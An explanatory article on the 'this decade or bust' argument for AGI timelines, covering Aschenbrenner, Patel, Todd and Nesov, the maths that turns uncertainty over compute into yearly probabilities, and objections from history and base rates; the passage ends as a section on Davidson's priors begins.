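# Should AGI Forecasts Concentrate on This Decade? The "This Decade or Bust" Argument

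## What does the "this decade or bust" argument claim?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do essentially all cognitive work about as well as skilled humans. Nobody knows when it will arrive, so forecasters tend to spread probabilities over many years rather than name a date. "This decade or bust" is an argument about the shape of that spread. Its proponents think AGI is unusually likely to arrive by about 2030, because the money, chips and research effort behind AI are growing at a pace that cannot last. If this growth ends without AGI, they think the wait may be long. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, used the phrase in a heading in June 2024. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and the writer Benjamin Todd published their own versions of the argument in 2025.

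Proponents of the argument claim that even someone who has no idea when AGI will come should give some decades more probability than others, although spreading it evenly seems more modest. They consider calendar time a poor unit for this kind of ignorance, because AI improves as developers put more resources into it, and developers use far more resources in some decades than in others. Similarly, a driver who knows that there is a petrol station somewhere ahead, but not how far, is more likely to reach it in an hour on the motorway than in an hour on a farm track.

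### The terms

A timeline distribution is the set of probabilities that a forecaster gives to each year in which AGI might arrive. An imaginary forecast made in December 2026 gives 6% to 2027, 9% to 2028, 10% to 2029 and 8% to 2030, then 5%, 4%, 3%, 2% and 2% to the next five years, and 1% a year from 2036 on. The mode is the most likely year, here 2029. The probability mass of a period is the total for all the years in it, so this decade, up to the end of 2030, has a mass of 33%. The median is the year by which the running total reaches 50%, here 2036. Because the mode is seven years before the median, the forecaster can call 2029 the most likely year and still give a 51% chance that AGI will not have arrived by the end of 2035.

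An order of magnitude (OOM) is a tenfold increase, so a hundredfold increase is two OOMs and a threefold increase is about half an OOM. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. *From GPT-4 to AGI*, an essay in Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, uses figures from the research group Epoch AI, which put the training compute of OpenAI's language models at about 4 × 10²¹ operations for GPT-2 in 2019 and between 8 × 10²⁴ and 4 × 10²⁵ for GPT-4 in 2023. The increase is between three and four OOMs.

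Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the gain from better algorithms since some reference date. If researchers find a method that reaches the same performance with a tenth of the operations, effective compute rises tenfold, or one OOM, without any additional chips. In *Will we have AGI by 2030?*, an article for the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, Todd calculates the growth for recent years. Developers have used about four times as much training compute each year, and better algorithms have made each operation about three times as effective. Effective compute has therefore grown about twelvefold a year, slightly more than one OOM.

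### Aschenbrenner's addendum

Most of Aschenbrenner's essay defends a particular date. He extends the trends that led from GPT-2 to GPT-4 by another four years and concludes that AGI by 2027 is "strikingly plausible". The "decade or bust" passage is an addendum with a separate argument, and it would survive if 2027 came and went. He opens it by admitting that he used to be more sceptical. Concentrating so much probability on the present decade looked to him like the familiar error of thinking one's own time special, and he thought that uncertainty about what AGI takes ought to smear the forecast out over many years. Set out in steps, the reasoning that changed his mind goes like this:

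1. Nobody knows what AGI takes, and the right way to express that ignorance is over OOMs of effective compute. The spread over years then depends on how fast developers cross the OOMs.
2. They are crossing them very fast, at about 5 OOMs in four years and more than 10 over the decade. Moore's law, the long-running trend of chip makers fitting ever more transistors on a chip, delivered only 1 to 1.5 OOMs per decade in its heyday.
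3. Much of this speed comes from one-time gains in spending, in chip specialisation and in the hiring of researchers.
4. Once those gains run out, in the early 2030s, progress through the OOMs will be several times slower.
5. The single most likely year for AGI therefore falls late in this decade or thereabouts.

The figures in the second step are rough. For the four years after GPT-4, Aschenbrenner expects 3 to 6 OOMs, with 5 as his best guess. He thinks 2 OOMs of extra physical compute are very likely and 3 are plausible, and he expects another 1 to 3 from algorithms. Even the low end of his overall range, continued for ten years, would give 7.5 OOMs, five times as many as Moore's law produced in its best decade. This somewhat overstates the difference, because Moore's law describes only hardware, while effective compute also includes bigger budgets and better algorithms. A closer comparison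 is with training compute, which he estimates grows by about half an OOM a year, or 5 per decade, three to five times the pace of Moore's law. His count also excludes what he calls "unhobbling", changes such as letting a model reason step by step or use tools, which make it more useful without much extra training.

The third step is the most complicated because the three gains run out in different ways. Spending a million dollars on one model used to seem outrageous, but Aschenbrenner expects the clusters of linked chips used to train models to cost $100 billion or even $1 trillion by the end of the decade. He thinks that is roughly the most that big companies can pay and that an economy can devote to them. After that, budgets can grow only as fast as GDP, at about 2% a year, so a tenfold increase would take about 116 years.

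The gains in chips come from specialisation. Developers moved from general-purpose processors to graphics chips, which designers then adapted to the transformer, the type of neural network behind modern language models. They also cut the precision of the numbers from 64 or 32 bits to 8. Each change brought a large improvement, but once a chip is built only for AI, designers cannot specialise it again.

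Research is the weakest of the three cases for a slowdown, as Aschenbrenner more or less concedes. AI companies can draw most of the world's scientific talent into the field only once, so the number of researchers must eventually stop multiplying. But a large workforce keeps making discoveries after it stops growing, so he also has to assume that researchers find the easy improvements first. He thinks they do, but he expects no hard limit. He calls algorithmic progress the hardest part to predict and the main source of his uncertainty about the 2030s.

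He concludes that the modal year should "certainly" fall around the end of this decade, though he allows that people can "reasonably disagree on the median" depending on how hard they think AGI will be. "Certainly" is too strong, because beliefs about difficulty that move the median can also move the mode. A forecaster convinced that AGI needs at least 15 OOMs more than GPT-4 would assign almost no probability to this decade, however fast progress is. The argument works for forecasters who spread their probability across the OOMs that developers are crossing now rather than concentrating it far beyond them.

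### Three claims under one slogan

People who say "this decade or bust" may mean that the most likely year for AGI to arrive is in this decade, that AGI is more likely than not to arrive during this decade, or that the yearly probability of its arrival falls afterwards. A forecaster can accept any one of these claims without accepting all three.

The hazard rate is the probability that AGI arrives in a given year if it has not arrived before. In the imaginary forecast above, 2030 gets a probability of 8%, and 75% of the probability remains at the start of that year, so the hazard rate is about 11%. For 2036, the same calculation gives 1% out of 51%, or about 2%. The plain probability of each successive year falls even when the hazard rate is constant, because AGI can arrive for the first time in 2028 only if it did not arrive in 2027. Proponents of the argument must therefore mean that the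 hazard rate itself falls.

For the same reason, the claim about the mode is weaker than it sounds. Someone who thinks AGI has a constant 2% chance of arriving each year, if it hasn't already, must name next year as the most likely year for it to arrive. The table compares that person with the imaginary forecaster and a third person who expects constant but much higher odds.

| Forecaster | Mode | Mass up to the end of 2030 | Median | Hazard rate after 2030 |
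|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady 2% a year | 2027 | 8% | 2061 | Stays at 2% |
| The imaginary forecast above | 2029 | 33% | 2036 | Falls to about 2% by 2036 |
| Steady 20% a year | 2027 | 59% | 2030 | Stays at 20% |

All three forecasts peak in this decade. Only the third puts most of its probability there, and only the second forecaster expects the odds to worsen if 2030 passes without AGI. Only the second forecast has the shape the slogan describes, but that forecaster still thinks AGI is twice as likely not to arrive this decade as to arrive.

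Aschenbrenner makes the claim about the mode in his addendum, and when he describes a "slow slog" after the early 2030s, that amounts to the claim about the hazard rate. The addendum doesn't support the claim about the mass. The essay's support for thinking that AGI will probably arrive by 2030 comes from the trend lines in the main text, where he says that the world is on course for AGI by 2027.

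### Patel's and Todd's versions

Patel took up the slogan in June 2025 but qualified it. He wrote that AGI timelines are "very lognormal", and that by "bust" he meant only that AGI is less likely to arrive in each later year. A lognormal distribution rises steeply to an early peak and then declines slowly. His reasons resemble Aschenbrenner's. Developers have been raising the training compute of leading systems more than fourfold a year, and they cannot keep that up beyond this decade, whether the limit is chips, power or the share of GDP. After 2030, progress has to come mostly from algorithms, where researchers will already have made many of the easier discoveries.

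Dwarkesh Patel was blunter about the date in an interview on the Bankless podcast the following month. If scaling is going to deliver AGI, he said, "it has to work by 2028"; otherwise the yearly probability "craters" and decades of further research may lie ahead. Yet he put his own timeline slightly beyond 2032. His median can fall after the period in which he thinks the odds are best if his forecast follows a lognormal curve. For example, if the median wait in mid-2025 was seven years and the logarithm of the wait has a standard deviation of 1 (an arbitrary but not extreme choice), the probability density peaks around the start of 2028, and about 40% of the probability lies before the end of 2030.

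The gap also reflects Patel's doubt that more compute alone would give models continual learning, the ability to keep improving on the job as a new employee does. He expected that to take new algorithms. Anyone who believes this should not lower the yearly probability too far in the early 2030s, because those algorithms may well be found after growth in compute has slowed. Patel's June post already used the word "craters", but its milder phrase, a lower probability for each further year, fits his own numbers better.

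Todd first published his article in March 2025 and updated it in October 2026. He argues that AGI is most likely to be discovered when the compute and labour going into AI are growing fastest, so he doubts the intuition that it is about equally likely in each five-year period. He thinks the present growth can last until at least 2028 but not much beyond 2030. For progress to continue or speed up, AI has to generate enough revenue to pay for its next round of training, and it has to start helping with research before companies run out of people to hire. Otherwise, progress slows. Todd estimates that if growth in both compute and the research workforce slows sharply, advances that used to take two years might take five to seven. Vladimir Nesov is more pessimistic in a 2025 post, *Slowdown After 2028*. He estimates that without a transformative commercial success by about 2029, it would take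 until around 2050 to repeat this decade's growth in pretraining compute (the compute used in a model's first and broadest stage of training).

Todd's update softened the "bust". In 2025 he described two futures, transformative AI by about 2030 or a slowdown, and gave them roughly equal odds. By October 2026 the 80,000 Hours forecast had three. Todd gives 40% to AI with transformative effects within the next few years. He gives 30% to a middle course, in which growth runs out when the original argument expected and progress starts to slow around 2029, but such systems still arrive before 2036. The remaining 30% includes a wait of decades. He warns that these numbers can move by 25 percentage points depending on the day, and they assume no major pause.

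The three authors also draw their lines in different places.

| Author | When the fast period ends | What counts as AGI | Overall timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner, 2024 | Early 2030s | AI that can fully do the work of an AI researcher or engineer | Mode late this decade or so |
| Patel, speaking to Bankless, 2025 | 2028, or 2030 at the latest | AI that does all white-collar work, or perhaps 90% of what people do at a desk | Slightly beyond 2032 |
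| Todd, for 80,000 Hours, 2026 | Around 2030, with 2028–2032 as the decisive years | AI that does almost all cognitive tasks better than humans | Above 50% by 2035 |

An AGI that appeared in 2032 would fall inside Todd's decisive years, and arguably inside Aschenbrenner's fast period, but well after Patel's deadline. Their thresholds for AGI differ at least as much. Aschenbrenner requires only an automated AI researcher, because he expects millions of copies of it to clear the remaining obstacles quickly, though robotics and adoption in fields like medicine and law may lag. Todd requires better-than-human performance at nearly all cognitive work. He reports that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expects one to three years between an AI that automates coding and one that beats human experts at almost everything. Given that gap, two people could watch the same events and disagree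 about whether AGI had arrived this decade.

Todd also uses a looser threshold. He says that the annual probability will fall substantially after 2028–2032 if AI "capable of contributing to AI research" has not arrived by then. Read literally, AI has already met that threshold. The same article cites surveys in which Anthropic's staff put the boost to their coding at fourfold, up from 1.25-fold seven months earlier, and OpenAI's statement that its strongest internal model can do the work of a human intern. The argument works only if the threshold is AI that contributes enough to make up for slower growth in compute and in the number of human researchers.

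## How does uncertainty about compute become a distribution over years?

Aschenbrenner starts from not knowing how much effective compute AGI needs and ends with a claim about when it is likely to arrive. A short piece of calculus connects the two and shows which parts of "this decade or bust" follow from fast growth alone and which depend on how hard a forecaster thinks AGI is.

### Probability per OOM, times OOMs per year

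Suppose AGI needs X more OOMs of effective compute than developers have used so far. A forecaster who doesn't know X can describe it with a density f(x), the probability per OOM at each distance x from today's level. If f is about 8% per OOM around x = 3, there is roughly an 8% chance that X lies between 2.5 and 3.5. Let x(t) be the number of OOMs above today's level that developers have reached by time t. Assume for now that the forecaster already has f and knows the path x(t), and that AGI arrives as soon as x(t) reaches X.

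AGI then arrives by time t only if X is no larger than x(t). So the probability of AGI by time t is the total of f over all distances from zero to x(t). The probability per year is the rate at which that total grows, and by the chain rule it is

g(t) = f(x(t)) · x′(t)

Here g(t) is the probability density at time t and x′(t) is the pace in OOMs per year. The probability per year equals the probability per OOM at the level developers have reached, times the number of OOMs they cross per year. For the driver looking for a petrol station, f is the chance per kilometre, x′ is the speed and g is the chance per hour.

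If the pace suddenly drops to a quarter of its previous value, g does too, unless f jumps at exactly the same point. The hazard rate drops by the same factor, because the remaining probability does not change instantly. This is true for both optimists and pessimists. Their beliefs about difficulty determine how high the yearly odds were before the drop and whether those odds recover later.

One reason to count in OOMs rather than single operations is that giving every operation an equal chance of being the one that suffices would put about 90% of the probability in the top OOM of any range. Someone who thought AGI needed somewhere between 10²⁵ and 10³⁵ operations would then be about 90% confident that it needed more than 10³⁴. Tom Davidson, in *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines*, avoids this by treating each 1% increase in the largest amount of compute used on one system as a new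 trial, with the same unknown chance of producing AGI. He links this choice to the belief that the requirement is uncertain across many OOMs, and to the idea that each doubling of compute brings similar qualitative progress.

### An even spread over OOMs

In the simplest case, a forecaster spreads the probability for AGI's compute requirement evenly over the next 12 OOMs (a log-uniform distribution), so each OOM holds one twelfth of the probability, or 8.3%. In this example, developers cross 1.2 OOMs a year for five years, close to Aschenbrenner's estimate of 5 OOMs in four years, and then slow to 0.3 OOMs a year.

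| Period | OOMs crossed | Probability | Probability per year | If spread evenly over 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First 5 years | 6 | 50% | 10% | 20% |
| Next 20 years | 6 | 50% | 2.5% | 80% |

The forecaster has no opinion about which order of magnitude of compute will be enough for AGI, but still gives each year of fast compute growth four times the probability of each year of slow growth.

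Running the formula backwards turns a forecast over years into a distribution over compute. The forecast in the last column, which seems more modest, gives the first five years only 20%. Someone who holds it and accepts the same path must put 20% on the first 6 OOMs and 80% on the next 6. The probability per OOM then jumps from 3.3% to 13.3% at exactly the point where developers run short of money. Nothing about the difficulty of AGI suggests such a jump. Anyone who defends the even spread over years has to dispute the path or deny that compute matters this much.

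The 50% is much less secure than the fourfold difference because it depends on where the range ends. If the forecaster doubles the range to 24 OOMs, the fast period holds 25% of the probability and the other 75% is spread over the 60 years after it. AGI is still four times as likely to arrive in each fast year as in each slow one, at 5% against 1.25%.

Davidson spread 80% of the probability evenly over 20 orders of magnitude of compute, or 4% for each. The range ran from the operations needed to run a human brain for two weeks up to the estimated total computation in the nervous systems of evolving animals. He reserved the other 20% for the possibility that AGI needs even more. By 2020 developers had crossed 2.7 of the 20 orders of magnitude without producing AGI, which left about 89% of the probability on larger amounts of compute.

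Davidson then tried two budgets for the largest training run by 2036, keeping his view of the difficulty of AGI the same and assuming that the price of compute would fall a hundredfold. With $100 million, up from about $4.6 million for OpenAI's GPT-3, developers would cross about 3.3 more orders of magnitude of compute. At 4 percentage points each, these would cover 13 of the remaining 89 points, which gave a 15% chance of AGI by 2036. With $100 billion, developers would cross about 6.3 orders of magnitude, and the chance rose to 29%.

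The lower budget turned out to be far too low. It implies that the largest training run in 2036 would use roughly 7 × 10²⁶ operations. In *Slowdown After 2028*, Nesov estimated that developers might already have used about 3 × 10²⁶ for the leading models of 2024, and that a single site due in 2026 could support 4 × 10²⁷.

### When AGI looks far away

An even spread that starts tomorrow favours the "this decade" argument, but many people think AGI is much further off. Suppose a second forecaster accepts the same path but describes the requirement with a normal distribution (a bell curve) centred 10 OOMs away, with a standard deviation of 3 OOMs. This forecaster is about two-thirds sure that AGI needs between 7 and 13 more OOMs.

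When the fast period ends, developers have crossed 6 OOMs and are 4 short of the centre, or 1.33 standard deviations. About 9% of a normal distribution lies below that point, so the fast period gets about 9% of the probability. The median comes when developers reach the centre. The last 4 OOMs take 13 years at the slow pace, so the median is about 18 years away.

Yet the most likely moment for AGI to arrive is the end of the fast period, when f is 5.5% per OOM and developers are crossing 1.2 OOMs a year. This gives a probability of 6.6% a year. When the pace slows to 0.3 OOMs a year, the probability drops to 1.6% a year. It then rises to 4.0% at the centre of the distribution, where f is 13.3% per OOM. The forecast therefore has a sharp peak at year five and a broad, lower one around year 18.

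The sharp peak contains very little probability. The rate of 6.6% applies only at the very end of year five, and the whole year gets 5.0%, while the decade around the median gets 38%. For this forecaster, the most likely decade begins about 13 years from now, although the most likely single year is the fifth.

How far away can the centre be before the mode moves there? Let the pace fall by a factor k, and let the centre lie d standard deviations beyond the compute reached at that moment. A normal density is e^(d²/2) times as high at its centre as it is d standard deviations away. The slowdown divides the later peak by k. The earlier peak is therefore the higher one as long as e^(d²/2) is less than k, which means

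d < √(2 ln k)

For k = 4, the limit is 1.67 standard deviations, or 5 OOMs if the standard deviation is 3 OOMs. The fast period covers the first 6 OOMs from today, so the mode stays at the end of that period until the centre is about 11 OOMs from today.

| Centre of the requirement | Probability in the 5 fast years | Yearly rate as the fast period ends | Yearly rate at the later peak | Median | Mode |
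|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 OOMs away | 25% | 12.8% | 4.0% | 12 years | Year 5 |
| 10 OOMs away | 9% | 6.6% | 4.0% | 18 years | Year 5 |
| 11 OOMs away | 5% | 4.0% | 4.0% | 22 years | A tie |
| 12 OOMs away | 2% | 2.2% | 4.0% | 25 years | Year 25 |

Someone who compares whole calendar years rather than instantaneous rates gets a slightly stricter limit, with the centre about 10.4 OOMs away.

Aschenbrenner's claim about the modal year depends on how unsure a forecaster is, as well as on how hard they think AGI is. If the second forecaster becomes more confident, cutting the standard deviation from 3 OOMs to 2, the median stays at 18 years. But the end of the fast period is now 2 standard deviations below the centre of the bell curve, which is beyond the limit, so the mode moves 13 years later, to the median. The claim can hold even for someone who gives the fast years little more than a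 5% chance.

A milder slowdown lowers the limit: if the pace only halves, the centre can be no more than 1.18 standard deviations beyond the compute reached. For raw training compute, Nesov calculated a slowdown factor of 3.7, close to the 4 used here, which gives a limit of 1.62. A commenter on his post preferred 2.8, which gives 1.43. But f describes effective compute, which also depends on algorithms. If algorithms kept improving threefold a year while raw compute slowed as Nesov expects, the pace would fall by a factor of only about 1.65, and the limit would be about one standard deviation. The shape of the forecast therefore depends heavily on how much research slows along with compute.

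Real forecasting models use the same calculation with more inputs. Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model* multiplies spending on training by the computation each dollar buys, adjusts the result for better algorithms, and compares it with a distribution of compute requirements to get a probability of transformative AI for each year. Transformative AI means AI that changes the world about as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. The compute requirement has a lognormal distribution, which is a bell curve in OOMs, according to Convergence Analysis' *Now THIS is forecasting*. Epoch removes the levels of compute that developers have already reached without producing transformative AI, and rescales the rest. The version that Convergence Analysis describes gave a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2025, 50% by 2033 and 79% by 2100. The probability rises by an average of 5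 percentage points a year between 2025 and 2033, and by about 0.4 points a year for the rest of the century.

### When AGI waits for an insight

Both imaginary forecasters base their forecasts entirely on compute. A more careful commenter on *A Bear Case*, a sceptical set of predictions about AI progress, thought transformative advances were more likely before about 2030 than after, but only "to the extent that scaling contributes to this probability". Patel's doubts about continual learning are a reason to take that condition seriously, because if AGI needs an idea that nobody has had yet, more compute may not bring it any closer.

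A third forecaster keeps the even spread over 12 OOMs but gives it only 60% of the probability. The other 40% goes to worlds in which AGI needs an insight that has a constant 3% chance of arriving each year, however much compute developers have. The compute worlds contribute 60% of 50%, or 30%, to the probability of AGI in the first five years. In the insight worlds, the chance that the insight arrives within five years is 1 − 0.97⁵, or about 14%, which contributes 40% of 14%, or about 6%. The total probability of AGI in the fast period, the first five years, therefore falls from 50% to about 36%.

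The rest of the forecast changes more. The yearly probability drops from 7.1% in year five to 2.5% in year six, a factor of 2.8 rather than 4. The median moves from five years to about eleven. The first forecaster was certain that AGI would arrive within 25 years, but now there is a 19% chance that it won't. So with moderate doubt about compute, the fast years still have the highest yearly probability of AGI, but AGI is no longer more likely than not to arrive in them.

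The 3% and the example's split between compute and ideas are arbitrary. AGI that needs both compute and a new idea would be harder to reach quickly. If the 40% went to worlds that require the insight as well as the compute, the fast period would hold about 33% of the probability. But researchers use compute to test ideas, so more of it may help them find the right one. Nesov thinks growth in compute makes most of the possible breakthroughs reachable. Some would then follow quickly, while others would still take years to work out. If he is right, much of the "insight" probability also belongs in the fast period, and that period's share rises back towards 50%.

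### Nesov's own numbers

Nesov gave his own distribution in 2025. He expected raw training compute to grow by another 2 orders of magnitude by about 2030, then by 3 more over the following fifteen years.

| Period | OOMs of training compute | Probability of AGI | Per OOM | Per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 to about 2030 | 2 | 30% | 15% | About 6% |
| 2030 to 2045 | 3 | 50% | 17% | 3.3% |
| After 2045 | Not stated | 20% | – | – |

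The two main periods have almost equal probability per OOM, but the earlier one has nearly twice as much per year. This is a milder version of the pattern from the even spread over 12 OOMs, because his pace only halves, from about 0.4 OOMs a year to 0.2. The later pace is also faster than the one in *Slowdown After 2028*, where he had compute growing 1.4-fold a year once budgets stop rising, which would add only about 2.2 OOMs in fifteen years.

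He did not spread the probability evenly within each period. He gave only a third of the 30% to the first OOM, which he expected to reach users in 2027 models. He put the median at about 2034. Spreading the 50% evenly over 2030 to 2045 would put it at 2036, so he must have given the early 2030s about 5% a year and the following decade less than 3% a year. His explanation is that developers will still be doing laborious engineering work in the early 2030s with the compute they already have. If that work does not produce AGI, he thinks AGI becomes less likely at that level of compute. The last 20% is partly for a coordinated pause in AI development, which he expects to last if governments ever establish a credible one.

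Nesov therefore doesn't expect a sharp drop at 2030. His yearly odds of AGI fall only from about 6% to 5% then, with a larger fall in the mid-2030s. He has since shifted his forecast slightly. The highest odds, about 10% a year, are now in 2027–2032, with lower odds in 2032–2038 and a median of 2032 or 2033. Two of the highest-odds years thus come after this decade ends.

### What the formula takes for granted

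The calculation treats the path x(t) as known, but it is uncertain. *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs*, from the Forecasting Research Institute, shows how much this matters by keeping Epoch's compute requirement and replacing some of the growth assumptions with forecasts from a tournament on existential risk. The median for transformative AI was 2036 with Epoch's own inputs, 2052 with the forecasts of the tournament's experts, and 2065 with those of its superforecasters (people with an exceptional record in forecasting contests).

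A forecast can also get the compute requirements roughly right and the years wrong. In 2020 the researcher Ajeya Cotra published *Bio Anchors*, a forecast that derived compute requirements from comparisons with biology. Astral Codex Ten's retrospective, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, finds that those requirements fit AI's progress since then rather well, although AGI now seems to be coming sooner than the report's median of the early 2050s. The retrospective looks for the mistake among the other inputs, such as growth rates, for which Epoch now has data from 2020 to 2025.

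A forecaster who is unsure which path compute will take can apply the formula to each possible path and average the results. Suppose the first forecaster thinks the fast period is equally likely to last three, five or seven years. The yearly probability is then 10% for three years, 7.5% for the next two, 5% for the two after that, and 2.5% for some time afterwards. The total for the first five years is 45% instead of 50%, and the yearly probability falls in steps instead of all at once. Since nobody knows when growth will slow, a sensible forecast should look more like this gradual decline than a sudden drop.

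AGI may also arrive some time after developers have enough compute for it. One reply to Nesov's post argues that progress trails compute because companies need time to learn how to run much larger training runs and to exhaust the ideas they can test on their existing chips. Its author expects that if compute growth slowed sharply by 2029, progress would not be obviously slower until 2031 or 2032. A delay like that shifts the whole distribution later, so some of the probability added by fast compute growth falls outside "this decade".

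Delays can also come from outside the AI companies. In the 2023 discussion of *A compute-based framework for thinking about the future of AI*, Matthew Barnett gave the compute requirement for transformative AI as a bell curve centred on 10³² operations with 2023 algorithms, with a standard deviation of about 3 OOMs, the same as the second forecaster's. Yet he first gave transformative AI a 2% chance before 2030, and a reader objected that Davidson's model, with a median requirement of 10³¹, gave 28%. Barnett replied that the model left out regulation, war and coordinated delays, and that robots were still unimpressive. He raised his figure to 5% and later to 18%, though he said this was largely to make his graph better reflect his views. The reader's objection has some force, because regulation might not come at all, so it should spread the forecast out more than it lowers the probability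 of the early years.

The conversion from compute to years assumes that the compute requirement stays fixed as developers approach it. Counting better algorithms as extra effective compute works when a new method saves the same proportion of compute at every scale, but the changes that Aschenbrenner calls "unhobbling" don't work this way. According to *Situational Awareness*, the evaluation group METR found that GPT-4's success on its set of agent tasks rose from 5% to nearly 40% through further training, tools and supporting software on the same base model. If changes like these bring AGI within reach of a smaller model, the requirement falls while x(t) stays the same. Davidson also points out in *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* that *Bio Anchors* allows some probability that no amount of compute would be enough with the algorithms of 2020. A forecaster who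 does the same has to scale down all the other probabilities.

The choice of compute as the scale has a large effect on the forecast. In his report on semi-informative priors, Davidson ran a similar calculation on three scales. When he treated each calendar year as a trial, his central estimate for AGI by 2036 was 4%. The estimate was 8% when he defined trials by growth in the total years researchers have worked on AI, and 15% when he defined them by growth in compute. A faster-growing input produces more trials in the same number of years. Part of the higher estimate for compute comes from a separate assumption that serious attempts at AGI may have begun only recently, which gives the failures since 1956 less weight.

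Some evidence suggests that compute is a reasonable choice. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025), Whitfill and colleagues studied the time horizon of AI models, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that a model can complete at a given success rate. Within two families of open models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, the logarithm of the time horizon rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of training compute. The line was the same for both families, although their developers used different algorithms. In their forecasting model, Whitfill and colleagues found that halving the growth rate of compute also halves the growth rate of the time horizon. This result assumes that AI cannot speed up its own software progress without more hardware, which they acknowledge is open to dispute. If AI can do that, x(t) could keep rising quickly, or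 even accelerate, after the growth in chips and spending has slowed.

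## Is it a fallacy to expect AGI in one's own decade?

People in many eras have thought their own time was special, and most were wrong. Aschenbrenner once rejected short timelines partly for this reason, and many readers of "this decade or bust" still do. Critics base the objection on the number of decades in which AGI could arrive, the failure of earlier predictions, or how long ambitious research usually takes, and each of these arguments depends on what a forecaster chooses to count.

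### The Copernican objection

In 1993 the astrophysicist J. Richard Gott proposed a rule for estimating how long things last. Copernicus had denied the Earth a special place, and Gott likewise assumed that there is nothing special about the moment at which an observer encounters a thing. If it has already lasted for a time n, the chance that it ends within a further time m is m/(m + n). Gott saw the Berlin Wall in 1969, when it was eight years old. Under his rule, it had a 25% chance of falling within two years and eight months and a 75% chance of falling within 24 years, and it fell 20 years after he saw it.

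If the wait for AGI began with the Dartmouth conference of 1956, the usual founding date of AI research, it has lasted about 70 years. Gott's rule then gives a chance of 4/74, or about 5%, that it ends in the four years up to the end of 2030.

In *Are we living at the hinge of history?*, the philosopher MacAskill (2020) gets far smaller numbers for a related claim, that people alive today are among the most influential who will ever live. He defines influence as how much good someone can expect to do by spending a given amount of resources directly. He argues that, before looking at any evidence, people should treat themselves as a random draw from everyone who will ever live. If a hundred trillion people are still to come, the chance of being among the million most influential is one in a hundred million. Raising that to one in ten would take evidence that multiplies the odds by about ten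 million. By comparison, a randomised trial that just reaches the usual threshold of statistical significance multiplies the odds by about three.

MacAskill also finds the claim "fishy". Someone who deals out a pack of cards in perfect order should suspect that nobody shuffled it. In the same way, someone whose reasoning puts them at the turning point of history should suspect the reasoning. People notice the importance of their own time more easily than that of other times. One of his examples is Li Si, who urged the ruler of Qin to conquer the rival Chinese states because this was "the one moment in ten thousand ages". (Qin did go on to unify China, so Li Si may not be the best example of misplaced excitement.)

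The warning about bias applies to AGI forecasts, but the tiny probability does not, because AGI could arrive in 2029 without making anyone alive then one of the million most influential people in history. The huge number of future people also matters less than it seems. *The hinge of history hypothesis* (Mogensen 2022) points out that someone who doesn't know the size of the future population N should average 1/N over the possibilities, and that small values of N dominate this average. If there is a 10% chance that the present generation is the last, the starting probability is at least 13 orders of magnitude higher than the one in a million trillion that MacAskill calculates for a galactic future. The same correction works for decades. A forecaster who gives a 10% chance that AGI will arrive in the next ten decades, with no idea which, has to give each decade 1%, even if civilisation lasts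 another million decades.

MacAskill himself thinks fast growth is the best reason to consider the present unusual. If the world economy grew by 2% a year for 10,000 years, each atom in the galaxy would have to produce 10¹⁹ times today's world output. Fast growth must therefore be limited to a small part of history, and while it lasts, people are "moving faster through the space of all technological inventions" and are more likely to hit on a decisive one. Aschenbrenner reasons the same way on a much shorter timescale. MacAskill's reservation is that the argument singles out the next few centuries or millennia, not the present century, let alone a single decade. To single out a decade, a forecaster needs to identify something that is growing much faster than the economy and will slow much sooner.

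### A record of failed predictions

Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, wrote in 1965 that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. Two years later Marvin Minsky, another founder, expected researchers to largely solve the problem of creating artificial intelligence within a generation.

In *How We're Predicting AI*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) examined a database of 257 predictions about AI going back to 1950, of which 95 gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each of these to a single year, using the midpoint when the forecaster gave a range. In 34 of the 95 predictions, human-level AI was 16 to 25 years away. The 15 predictions that had already failed were made about as far ahead as the others. A cynical explanation is that a date about twenty years away makes a forecaster's work seem relevant, but arrives too late to embarrass them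 during their career.

Another cynical theory, the Maes–Garreau law, holds that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from dying. Armstrong and Sotala estimated the forecaster's life expectancy for 55 predictions, and only 12 of the predicted dates fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death. AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law* reports almost no correlation (−0.017) between forecasters' ages and how long they expected to wait for AI, whereas the law implies that older forecasters would expect a much shorter wait.

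Armstrong and Sotala's most damning result, that experts' forecasts look like everyone else's, came from a spreadsheet mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, found that the column they had apparently read as "expert" recorded whether a prediction relied on expert authority. Five people, including Ray Kurzweil, appeared in both groups. Armstrong then sorted the predictions again by who had made them. Predictions of AI 10 to 25 years ahead made up 54% of those from researchers working specifically on AGI, 47% of those from futurists and 27% of those from other AI researchers. The habit of predicting AI in about twenty years is real, but fairly weak among other AI researchers, whose opinion should count for most. MIRI, a research institute, adds that the database probably contains too many optimists, because people who think AI is close are more likely to publish a prediction.

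The most recent forecasts don't fit the pattern. In 2024 Aschenbrenner argued for AGI by 2027, only three years ahead, so he will soon find out whether he was right. But a short deadline doesn't make a forecast more likely to be correct. The same database includes a failed 2011 forecast that AIs would be replacing scientists within a decade.

Karnofsky (2021), in *Forecasting transformative AI*, doubts that there was a long series of false alarms about human-level AI. He relies on a historical review which found that hype about it peaked between 1956 and 1973. Few experts treated it as a medium-term prospect after that, and the excitement of the early 1980s was mostly about commercial software for narrow tasks. If this is right, the field has had only one large false alarm, which is little evidence for or against new forecasts.

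Experts also still disagree widely. Forethought's *Broad Timelines* cites Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who in early 2025 expected AI smarter than almost all humans in 2026 or 2027. It contrasts him with Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Epoch AI, whose median for the full automation of remote work is 2045. Someone who concludes that experts can't predict when AGI will arrive should ignore all their forecasts, including the late ones, and then has to fall back on what they would have believed without any experts.

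### What to believe before looking at AI itself

Davidson tried to work out that starting point by imagining someone who went into isolation in 1956 and received only a yearly report on how much effort had gone into AI and whether AGI had arrived. He then asked what that person should have believed in 2021.

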